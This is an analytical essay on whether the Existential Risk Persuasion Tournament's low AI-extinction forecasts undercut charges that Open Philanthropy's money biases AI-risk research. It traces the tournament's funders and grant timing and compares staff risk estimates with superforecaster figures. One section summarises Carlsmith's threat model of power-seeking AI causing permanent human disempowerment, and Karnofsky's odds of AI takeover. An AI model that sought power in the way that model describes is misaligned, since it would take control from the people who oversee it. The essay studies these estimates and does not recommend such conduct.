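# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's low AI extinction forecasts as evidence on funder bias

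## The charge of funder bias and the case offered against it

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the probability of events ranging from near-term technical milestones to human extinction, including extinction caused by artificial intelligence by 2100. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Participants also forecast "catastrophe", defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

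The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups of participants as having different claims to knowledge about the future. Domain experts specialised in a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war, while superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-run accuracy goes along with any particular view of the long run. They had the two groups talk, put people in teams and offered money for accuracy. The hope, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that expertise and forecasting skill would together converge on good numbers, but this didn't happen. The median superforecaster put AI extinction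 by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one chance in 260, but this figure is for the superforecasters only, not the whole tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the results in 2023. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier studies popularised the word "superforecaster". People have since used the 0.38% forecast of AI extinction in an argument about funder bias.

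Most of the money in question comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a priority area in 2016, as Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* recounts, and became the field's largest philanthropic funder. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, after the tournament and most of the dispute that followed. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Many people in the movement prioritize existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

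Critics say that this money makes research on AI more alarming than the evidence warrants. This "doom funding" charge is an accusation of funder bias, which occurs when a funder's views or interests shift what researchers study, find, publish or repeat. Many critics are also risk skeptics, who think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but a person can dislike Open Philanthropy's influence and still worry about AI.

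### What the critics say the money buys

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, has made the charge most bluntly. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires and their "propaganda money". He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that work on AI risk or campaign for strict regulation. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. By her account, Open Philanthropy is "by far" the largest giver. She concludes that the ecosystem is "top down", with no grassroots movement behind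 it.

A map of donors is good evidence of who funds whom, but not of whether a recipient would have reached a different conclusion with other funding. Sacks added a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll is weak support, because the two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the poll mostly reflects worries that the donors did little to spread. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential and also poses "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agree.

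Politico had made a narrower and better documented case two years earlier. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Politico found Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. The funding was legal because a 1970 statute lets nonprofits pay for staff in Congress and the federal government.

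One channel was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Politico described as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy (cited in Tani 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in government or at think tanks such as RAND (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*). It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By comparison, Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

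The Politico evidence shows that people funded by Open Philanthropy had access to those writing AI law, but not what any of them advised. The critics in Politico's report also disagree with Sacks about whom the money helps. They feared that talk of long-term risk would distract Congress from immediate rules that would constrain tech companies, and they noted the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks sees the same funder as an enemy of the industry, and agrees with the critics only that its money draws attention towards catastrophe.

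Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* belongs to the first camp. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, campaigns on the effects of automated systems on people's rights, and they say it takes long-term risks seriously. They complain that effective altruism and longtermism (roughly, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions) receive "outsized resources", including $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, and so set the agenda, drawing attention away from present harms. They also argue that a probability of some unprecedented AI event is a set of personal opinions gathered by polling, and that presenting it as a measurement gives it false precision. That objection applies equally to 0.38%, 5% and 50%, so a low forecast does little to answer them.

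The dispute closest to the tournament is about a survey by AI Impacts, a research group partly funded by Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist donors. It polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half of them put the probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or more, and the press reported this as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association, read the questions and declined to take part because many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University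 of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, saying the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying any mechanism.

Other complaints were about who answered the survey. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people, and roughly 14% responded. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that the sample leaned towards junior people and people keen to have a say. She also pointed out that the survey still left out the main AI ethics conferences.

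Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey ought to ask. On bias, she pointed to an essay she had written setting out the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and said her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". Her essay is a fair answer to the suggestion that AI Impacts has an official position. It does less to answer the complaint about framing, since an even-handed person can still write a leading question. But Dietterich's objections to the wording would be just as strong if the National Science Foundation had paid for the survey. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that a funder had influenced a question, and the link was inferred from the funding and the wording leaning the same way.

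By late 2025 the argument had reached newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Its donors include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks. Tarbell's fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits critical of it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which added a disclosure. Tani, who first reported the complaint, says the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself.

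The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed what the 2025 fellows had written and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It did not compare this with what AI reporters on ordinary salaries write about, so the finding is weak evidence of funder influence. Its list of suspect subjects includes deepfakes, cheating, chatbots and self-harm, and data centres' energy use, few of which have anything to do with extinction. The Examiner also observed that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any editor a reason to run these stories whoever pays the reporter. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, says that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy, and Tani notes that some of their work has been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

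The Examiner's better point is about volume. Tarbell went from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025 while newsrooms were cutting staff. Even if every one of those reporters were scrupulously independent, readers would still get more coverage of AI's dangers than the outlets would have funded themselves. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a later newsletter attack on the same programme, refers to a "Tarbell-media stenographer pipeline". Calling reporters stenographers implies that they take dictation, which is a far stronger accusation than one about volume, and a tally of topics cannot support it.

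### Four claims inside the charge

People who argue about doom funding tend to slide between four claims that need quite different evidence.

1. *Alteration.* The funder gets researchers to change what they found, so that a low estimate comes out higher or a summary reads grimmer than the data behind it.
2. *Suppression.* The funder keeps unwelcome findings from appearing at all.
3. *Punishment.* The unwelcome finding appears, and its authors then lose their funding.
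4. *Selection.* The funder picks people and questions that lean one way, and after that has no need to interfere with anybody.

Alteration should leave evidence in drafts or emails, or a visible gap between the data and the write-up. Suppression is harder to detect from outside because the evidence is an unpublished paper. Punishment should show up in grant records, but a researcher who softens a conclusion for fear of it leaves no trace there. Selection can happen even when everyone is completely honest, so it is the easiest of the four claims to believe and the hardest to show in any individual study.

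Nearly all the evidence above concerns selection, in which funding determines who gets to work and on what. The examples are the fellows in Washington, the wording of the AI Impacts questions and the subjects that Tarbell's reporters cover. No one in these disputes has produced an altered estimate, a suppressed study or a researcher who lost a grant for being too optimistic. Such things, especially suppression, may still have happened, but the critics' case does not depend on them.

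Selection is also hard to distinguish from ordinary philanthropy. A foundation that thinks AI is dangerous will pay people to study the danger, much as a cancer charity pays oncologists, and there is nothing improper in that. But the resulting research can mislead readers who take it as a fair sample of what informed people think. The serious form of the doom funding charge is that Open Philanthropy's grants have produced research that misleads in this way.

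### The reply from the tournament

The XPT comes into this as a counterexample. No named defender of Open Philanthropy seems to have written the reply out in full, but assembled from its parts it goes like this:

1. Open Philanthropy thought the risk from AI was high.
2. Open Philanthropy paid for the tournament.
3. The tournament found that the risk was low.
4. FRI published that finding.
5. Open Philanthropy went on funding FRI.

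Therefore, the reply concludes, Open Philanthropy's money does not buy alarm.

The steps match the four claims fairly well. A low number in the final report counts against alteration, the report's publication counts against suppression, and the later grants count against punishment. Only the payment bears on selection, because a funder that pays for a study asking many outsiders about its central worry is clearly not limiting itself to people and questions that favor its view.

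The usual version of this reply is wrong about the payment. In 2023 Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote on the foundation's behalf that "We did not provide any funding specifically for the XPT". The word "specifically" matters, because Open Philanthropy did fund related work. It had supported planning work by Tetlock in October 2021, according to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, and in December 2022, after the forecasting had ended, it recommended $6.3 million for FRI's future research. It therefore had a relationship with the people behind the tournament both before and after, and FRI had good reason to care what it thought. That is still relevant to suppression and punishment. But because Open Philanthropy did not choose to fund this particular test of its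 own beliefs, the reply loses most of its force against selection, the claim for which the critics have the most evidence.

The remaining premises hold up better, but each needs qualification. "High" has to be backed by a number for the same outcome and period as the 0.38%. "Low" describes the median superforecaster's forecast of extinction, and excludes both the domain experts' forecasts and the forecasts of lesser catastrophes. FRI did publish the results, and Schukraft called them "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" while announcing a $75,000 prize for them. Open Philanthropy also continued the funding, recommending a further $10.08 million for FRI in February 2025. How much credit the funder deserves for these actions depends on what it had already committed when it learned the results, so each premise has to be checked, starting with the payment.

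## Who paid for the tournament, and when

Two donors covered the cost of running the XPT. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grant fund within the effective altruism movement, gave $200,000, and a donor the fund did not name gave another $372,000. Open Philanthropy made grants before and after the tournament, and their dates matter because a grant can only influence work that is still unfinished.

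### Open Philanthropy and Tetlock before 2021

In December 2015 Tetlock posted on Twitter about a plan to turn pundits' vague predictions into explicit probabilities. Open Philanthropy's staff, several of whom already followed his research, contacted him to ask about his funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, in March 2016 the foundation recommended $500,000 for him to spend on any of his forecasting work.

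One idea they discussed, "Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments", looks like a precursor of the XPT. Experts on both sides of a polarised issue, such as the Affordable Care Act, would write forecasting questions about it and then answer them. In its published reasons for the grant, the foundation said it wanted explicit forecasts to become a normal part of political argument and thought Tetlock had a very strong record. It didn't mention AI. Tetlock had built that record without Open Philanthropy. The US intelligence community's research arm had sponsored the tournaments of 2011 to 2015 in which his team identified the superforecasters.

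Open Philanthropy called the 2016 grant a one-off, but later made a larger one. Its *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017) describes a $1.55 million grant for a system that would reward people for reasoning well together, whether in a policy debate or a forecasting exercise. Tetlock led the work with the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Daniel Kahneman. The foundation added $250,000 in February 2019, but it is unclear whether the $1.55 million includes that sum. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy investigated the grant.

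These grants paid for general research on judgement years before anyone designed the XPT, so they are very unlikely to have influenced it. But by 2021 Tetlock had received at least $2 million from Open Philanthropy and had good reason to see it as a likely source of more funding.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, first recommended Philip Tetlock's research in 2020. The charity's *Professor Philip Tetlock's forecasting research* says the recommendation drew on the expertise and background research of current and former Open Philanthropy staff. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy had made several unrelated grants to Founders Pledge.

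Members of Founders Pledge then paid for a methods paper by the three people who would receive the LTFF's tournament grant: Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago; Pavel Atanasov, a decision psychologist; and Tetlock. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a way to reward long-range forecasts without waiting until 2100 for the outcomes. The organisers split accurate forecasters at random into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer, which lets them score people within days. The paper advises treating such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies" for real accuracy.

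It came out in March 2022, three months before the XPT opened. Open Philanthropy was only remotely involved, in that its staff had helped another charity decide that Tetlock was worth backing. Tetlock was best known for finding that experts are poor forecasters, so he would have been an unwise choice for a funder who wanted someone to endorse specialists' fears about AI.

### The $572,000 budget

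In 2021, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money to run an existential risk forecasting tournament. *July 2021*, the fund's report on its grants up to that month (by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), first listed the award at $572,000. An update reduced it to $200,000 because another donor had covered the remaining $372,000. The LTFF paid about 35% of the original $572,000, and the unnamed donor paid about 65%.

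FRI reportedly thanks the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, alongside the LTFF in the acknowledgments of its 2023 paper. The foundation is a natural guess for the missing donor, but the thanks could be for money that arrived later or for work other than running the tournament. The LTFF's report contains no clue to the donor's identity. If Schukraft was right that Open Philanthropy gave nothing "specifically for the XPT", Open Philanthropy wasn't the donor. Anyone who uses the XPT to draw conclusions about its funders is still leaving out the largest one, whose views on AI nobody can check without a name.

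In the same report, the LTFF said it had received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, one of the large donors in Weiss-Blatt's account. The fund's 18 grants in that round totaled $982,469. The report doesn't match donations to grants, but Tallinn's contribution was large enough that his connection to the tournament's budget is better documented than Moskovitz's.

### What the LTFF hoped to get

Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, wrote the entry on the tournament. She thought its main value would be existential risk forecasts that were "more externally-credible than our current best". She guessed that the current best were the odds the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice*. She expected the credibility to come from the organisers' backgrounds, especially Tetlock's.

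The fund agreed to pay for the forecasts before anyone knew what they would be, and Tetlock's name would make a low number as credible as a high one. If the fund wanted an endorsement of Ord's odds, the tournament was a risky way to get it. A critic could still read Bergal's comments as a wish for a respected name to support numbers that the movement already believed, since she asked for credibility with outsiders and didn't say that she doubted Ord's odds.

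The plan the fund approved was also poorly suited to producing alarm. Experts would choose ten long-run questions about existential risks and twenty short-run questions that might give early warning of them. The experts and two groups of superforecasters would answer all thirty, with accuracy scores for the short-run questions and reciprocal scoring for the long-run ones. Mixed teams of experts and superforecasters would then write explanations of the superforecasters' median answers. Each team would earn more money the further its explanations moved the other team's experts towards those medians.

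The original persuasion payments would have rewarded moving the specialists towards the superforecasters' views. That would have suited a funder that wanted high forecasts only if it expected the superforecasters to be more worried than the specialists. Later stages would have tested the explanations on a representative sample of the public and, after one to three years, checked whether taking part had made anyone more accurate on the short-run questions.

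Bergal made one arrangement that could have brought the fund's outlook into the tournament. She considered the three organisers strong on forecasting but less familiar with existential risk, so she asked Max Daniel to check in with them regularly and introduce them to relevant people in the existential risk community. Daniel chaired the LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, from mid-2021. An adviser like this can affect which experts hear about a tournament and which arguments its organisers take seriously. Bergal and colleagues don't say what came of the check-ins. Any effect on recruitment would mainly have changed the experts' forecasts, but the 0.38% came from the superforecasters, whom Tetlock's circle already knew.

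### The planning grant of October 2021

The closest Open Philanthropy came to paying for the XPT was a grant in October 2021. Its *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* records $275,000 for a team led by Tetlock to write a detailed plan for a "possible large-scale forecasting tournament". The aim was to learn how to get accurate forecasts about distant and sometimes hard-to-define events. That would also fairly describe the XPT, which opened eight months later with Tetlock among its leaders. The grant was larger than the LTFF's contribution to the tournament itself.

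The dates are evidence against the idea that the grant paid for the XPT's basic design. The LTFF had the organisers' plan, with its expert and superforecaster groups, reciprocal scoring and persuasion payments, by July 2021, and gives its payout date as 2 October 2021. It would have been odd for Open Philanthropy to call a tournament "possible" when the organisers had already designed it and found money for it. The phrase fits a later, bigger project better. Open Philanthropy also says that its December 2022 grants to FRI followed on from this planning work, so it evidently saw the planning as a step towards FRI's wider research.

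Muehlhauser's earlier account agrees with Schukraft's. In spring 2022, while the organisers were still recruiting experts, he said publicly that Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament. He said he had read an internal summary of it and found it exciting, and that he expected to fund later forecasting work on existential risk, which would ideally learn from its results. Schukraft's denial came in September 2023, when the results were already known, so a suspicious reader might wonder whether hindsight had shaped it. Knowledge of the results could not have shaped Muehlhauser's statement, because he made it before the tournament had produced any forecasts.

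Neither denial rules out some spillover between the projects. Tetlock was planning two tournaments within the same few months, and a researcher who solves a problem for one project will use the solution in the other. No published document shows whether any of the $275,000 paid for work that was used in the XPT. If some of it did, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the tournament's design but had no part in the forecasts.

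### The LTFF's ties to Open Philanthropy

The stronger argument for Open Philanthropy's involvement is that Bergal was working for both it and the LTFF when she recommended the tournament grant. She joined the LTFF in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and took a job at Open Philanthropy that April. She wrote at the top of her grant reports that the views were her own and not her employer's, and that money from the LTFF should not be taken as a sign that Open Philanthropy would give any.

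EA Funds, the organisation that runs the LTFF, described these ties in 2023. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and met regularly with the head of EA Funds to give advice, including on strategy. Open Philanthropy employees who worked for the funds did so as volunteers. Daniel also joined Open Philanthropy, but not until November 2022, after the forecasting had finished.

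Open Philanthropy also became a major donor to the LTFF. Bergal, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, an account of the fund's grants in late 2021, reports that it received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy at the end of that year. It had applied to large institutional funders in the second half of 2021 because it wanted to make more grants. A second award came in February 2022. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* lists $7,783,000 over two years for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund to pass on to others. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, which pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.)

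Both awards came after the LTFF had decided to back the tournament, so neither can have paid for that decision. But a fund that hoped for support from Open Philanthropy might well have kept Open Philanthropy's preferences in mind. The disclaimer at the top of Bergal's reports doesn't settle the matter, because an employee can sincerely give her own opinion and still hold it for the same reasons that got her hired.

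EA Funds itself treated the overlap as a problem. In 2023 it announced that the chairs of both funds would step down and that it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. It hoped the change would, among other benefits, "increase people's willingness to disagree with Open Philanthropy". It would not have listed that benefit unless it thought some people were holding back. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than most of what the outside critics have offered, though it concerns the movement in general and doesn't mention forecasters.

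Critics who treat the LTFF as part of Open Philanthropy have to accept that Open Philanthropy helped pay for the XPT, a test of its own worldview by people it didn't control. That restores much of the premise that Schukraft's denial removed. If defenders want Open Philanthropy to get credit for the LTFF's grant, they also have to count the LTFF's money when critics add up how much of the field depends on one foundation. Judging by the dates, the LTFF looks like a separate fund whose chair had a second job at Open Philanthropy, which gives either side only a little support.

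### December 2022 and the write-up

Forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Tegan (2022) announced the organisers' new institute, FRI, on 13 December in *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we’re hiring)*. That same month, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to FRI totalling $6,305,675 over three years, about eleven times what the tournament had cost to run.

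The stated purpose was to advance forecasting as a tool for improving public policy and reducing existential risk, including by building a new forecasting platform and testing different techniques. The XPT's forecasting was over, but its analysis had barely begun, though Schukraft's phrase "future research" makes the whole tournament sound finished. In its launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute said that over the next two years it would analyse and report on the tournament and start several new projects. Karger and Tetlock were on its core team of six.

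So Open Philanthropy was funding the institute's research during the seven months when raw forecasts were being turned into a working paper. FRI hasn't published a breakdown of who paid for that work. The money could have come from the tournament's original budget, the new grants or another donation. But Open Philanthropy had committed more than $2 million a year to a young organisation with six core staff, so some of its money very probably supported their work on the paper. That would not contradict Schukraft's denial, which covered only funding for the XPT itself.

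Nothing published shows whether Open Philanthropy knew the results when it made these grants. It could have known, since a median takes minutes to calculate once the forecasts are in, and Muehlhauser had already read one internal document about the tournament. It could equally have decided earlier, since foundations rarely settle on $6 million in six weeks, and Muehlhauser had said in the spring that he expected to fund this kind of work. If the foundation had seen the 0.38% median before making the grants, they are good evidence against the claim that it punishes unwelcome findings. Otherwise, they show only that it liked Tetlock's research, which had been clear since 2016.

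Open Philanthropy notes that it updated the grant amount in June 2023, a month before the working paper appeared. It gives neither the earlier figure nor the reason, so the change could have been an increase, a cut or a correction. By then the foundation is more likely to have known the forecasters' conclusions, so an increase would strengthen the defence a little.

The timing matters for the four claims in the "doom funding" charge. As far as anyone has shown, Open Philanthropy was not funding the tournament while the forecasters were making their forecasts. It was funding FRI while FRI decided how to analyse the forecasts, what to put in the summary and whether to publish, and a funder could have had the results altered or suppressed at those stages. A defender of the foundation can therefore point out that it was funding the institute when the low forecast was published.

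The table separates four stages: designing the tournament, collecting the forecasts, analysing them and publishing the results.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Stages the money could have touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Tetlock's forecasting work in general | None directly |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $1.55 million, with $250,000 added in 2019 that this may include | Research on collaborative reasoning | None directly |
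| Before March 2022 | Members of Founders Pledge | Not stated | Methods paper on existential risk forecasting | Design |
| By July 2021 | LTFF | $200,000 | The tournament | Design and data collection; possibly analysis |
| Not stated | Unnamed donor | $372,000 | The tournament | Design and data collection; possibly analysis |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $275,000 | Planning a "possible" large tournament | Possibly design |
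| End of 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $2,583,000 | Support for the LTFF | None directly; came after the LTFF's decision |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $7,783,000 over two years | Regranting by the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund | None directly; came after the LTFF's decision |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $6,305,675 over three years | FRI's research | Probably analysis and publication |

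## What the funders had said about AI risk

By July 2023, when FRI published the tournament's results, several Open Philanthropy employees had given numerical estimates of the risk from AI. Every estimate was more than ten times the median superforecaster's 0.38% forecast for extinction. But the employees were mostly estimating something broader than extinction, and some assumed that advanced AI would be built, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

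### Carlsmith's six steps

The most detailed estimate came from a research analyst at the foundation. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to disaster into six steps, all of which had to happen by 2070. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it (65%).
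2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

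Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022, a month before the tournament opened, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%.

He used "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would normally count, but so would a world in which billions of people survived under machines they could never again control.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the figure. His low and high values for each step gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also wrote that the people he discussed AI with were "heavily selected" for being worried about it, as he was, since he had chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He came close to admitting a selection effect, but that doesn't show that the job changed his mind, because worried people apply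 for such jobs.

### Karnofsky, Cotra and the contest panel

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022), he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He restated this range more generally that December in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. The range shows which opinions he found reasonable, but only loosely indicates what he would have forecast. A list of well-known estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gives his as 50%, "on a somewhat related question".

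Ajeya Cotra, who later ran the foundation's grants for technical AI safety, was best known for a 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive, with a median estimate of about 2050. In an online discussion in 2022, she put her personal probability of doom from AI at roughly 25%, without specifying a date or defining doom.

The closest thing to an institutional figure came in March 2023, when Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest for essays that might change its mind. One question was how likely humans are to suffer an existential catastrophe because they lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it is developed by 2070. AGI here means roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. Open Philanthropy (2023) disclosed that the answers of the staff judging the contest ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

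The panel was anonymous and included people from both the global health and longtermist sides of the foundation. Open Philanthropy said that its published work on AI, including Carlsmith's and Cotra's, "broadly represents" the panel's views. Carlsmith had described the views in his report as his own, and the judges' estimates varied tenfold, so it would be wrong to attribute a single official number to the foundation. Still, it chose to publicize the range, and nobody on the panel was below about 5%, so it is fair to say that Open Philanthropy's staff thought the risk was high.

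### The estimates side by side

| Who | Date | Event | Deadline | Assumes advanced AI? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (median) | October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | No | 0.38% |
| XPT domain experts (median) | October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | No | 3% |
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | No | About 5% |
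| Carlsmith | May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | No | Over 10% |
| Cotra | 2022 | "Doom", undefined | None given | Not stated | About 25% |
| Karnofsky | December 2022 | AI takeover | None given | Not stated | Reasonable views lie between 10% and 90% |
| Contest panel | March 2023 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI | None given | Yes, by 2070 | About 5% to 50% |

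Carlsmith's deadline is 30 years earlier than the tournament's, and he said a later one would raise his figure. Correcting for the dates therefore widens the gap, but correcting for the other two differences, in the event being forecast and in the assumption about AGI, narrows it.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that 78 of the superforecasters answered after the tournament. Their median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they had to assume AGI by 2070, and to 3% when the deadline for extinction also moved to 2200. The contest set no deadline for the catastrophe itself, so 3% is the better figure to compare with the panel's 5% to 50%.

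That still leaves the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy paid for a second set of superforecasts that helps here. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a commercial forecasting company, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports that, as of May 2023, the superforecasters put the probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI by 2070.

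On nearly the same question, the superforecasters' estimate was slightly above that of the least worried member of the contest panel and about an eighth of the most worried member's. The comparison is rough because these superforecasters weren't the same group as in the tournament, and reading a long report on the danger may have made them more worried. Even so, a gap that starts at between 13 and 130 times shrinks to about eight times at most.

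Forecasts differ more on Carlsmith's own question, which doesn't assume that AGI arrives. The Good Judgment group gave a 1% chance that all six steps in his argument would hold by 2070, compared with his original estimate of 5% and his later one of more than 10%. Multiplying the group's median for each step gives only about 0.2%, so the 1% figure is itself rather uncertain.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps, at 80%, 90% and 58% against his 65%, 80% and 40%. They thought people would probably build these systems and find them hard to make safe. But they gave only 25% to the trillion-dollar damage and 5% to its growing into permanent disempowerment, against his 65% and 40%. For the last step, that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe, they gave 40% against his 95%. Carlsmith regards that step as largely a question of ethics, and the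 answer depends partly on what one thinks of the machines.

Carlsmith shifted his view only a little towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he questioned how far their skill extends to questions decades away, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. But he conceded that the low forecasts should make him less confident, since high ones would have made him more so.

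This contract is better evidence against selection than the XPT, because here Open Philanthropy chose to pay outsiders to test a staff member's estimate, and the staff member published their lower answer. The foundation deserves only part of the credit, since the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, had started the project in 2022 and Open Philanthropy took it over when FTX collapsed. But it could easily have dropped the project. The contest's organiser, Schukraft, also mentioned a separate project in which the foundation was working directly with "smart people who disagree with us about AI risk".

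### The donors who did pay for the tournament

There is much less evidence of what the tournament's own donors thought. Bergal had taken Toby Ord's odds as the benchmark, and Hadshar notes that Ord gave existential catastrophe from AI a 10% chance by 2120. That is about 26 times the superforecasters' extinction figure, but it covers a broader event and a later date. Carlsmith thanks Bergal for comments on his report, so she knew the case for worry, but neither fact shows what her own estimate was.

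Elon Musk has warned publicly since 2014 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. If his foundation's money helped run the tournament, it came from a donor with no obvious reason to hope for a forecast of 0.38%. His warning is too general to go in the table, and nothing from the anonymous donor can go in it either. The reply built on the XPT uses Open Philanthropy's beliefs largely because Open Philanthropy published so many of them.

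### Yudkowsky's opposite accusation

While the critics in Washington think Open Philanthropy spread too much alarm, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it spread too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI, and expects such AI to kill everyone unless something changes. His *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) argues that before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the foundation promoted two mistaken beliefs, that AGI was about 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10%, and let them control its grants. He remembers Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect its funding decisions to be based on views like these.

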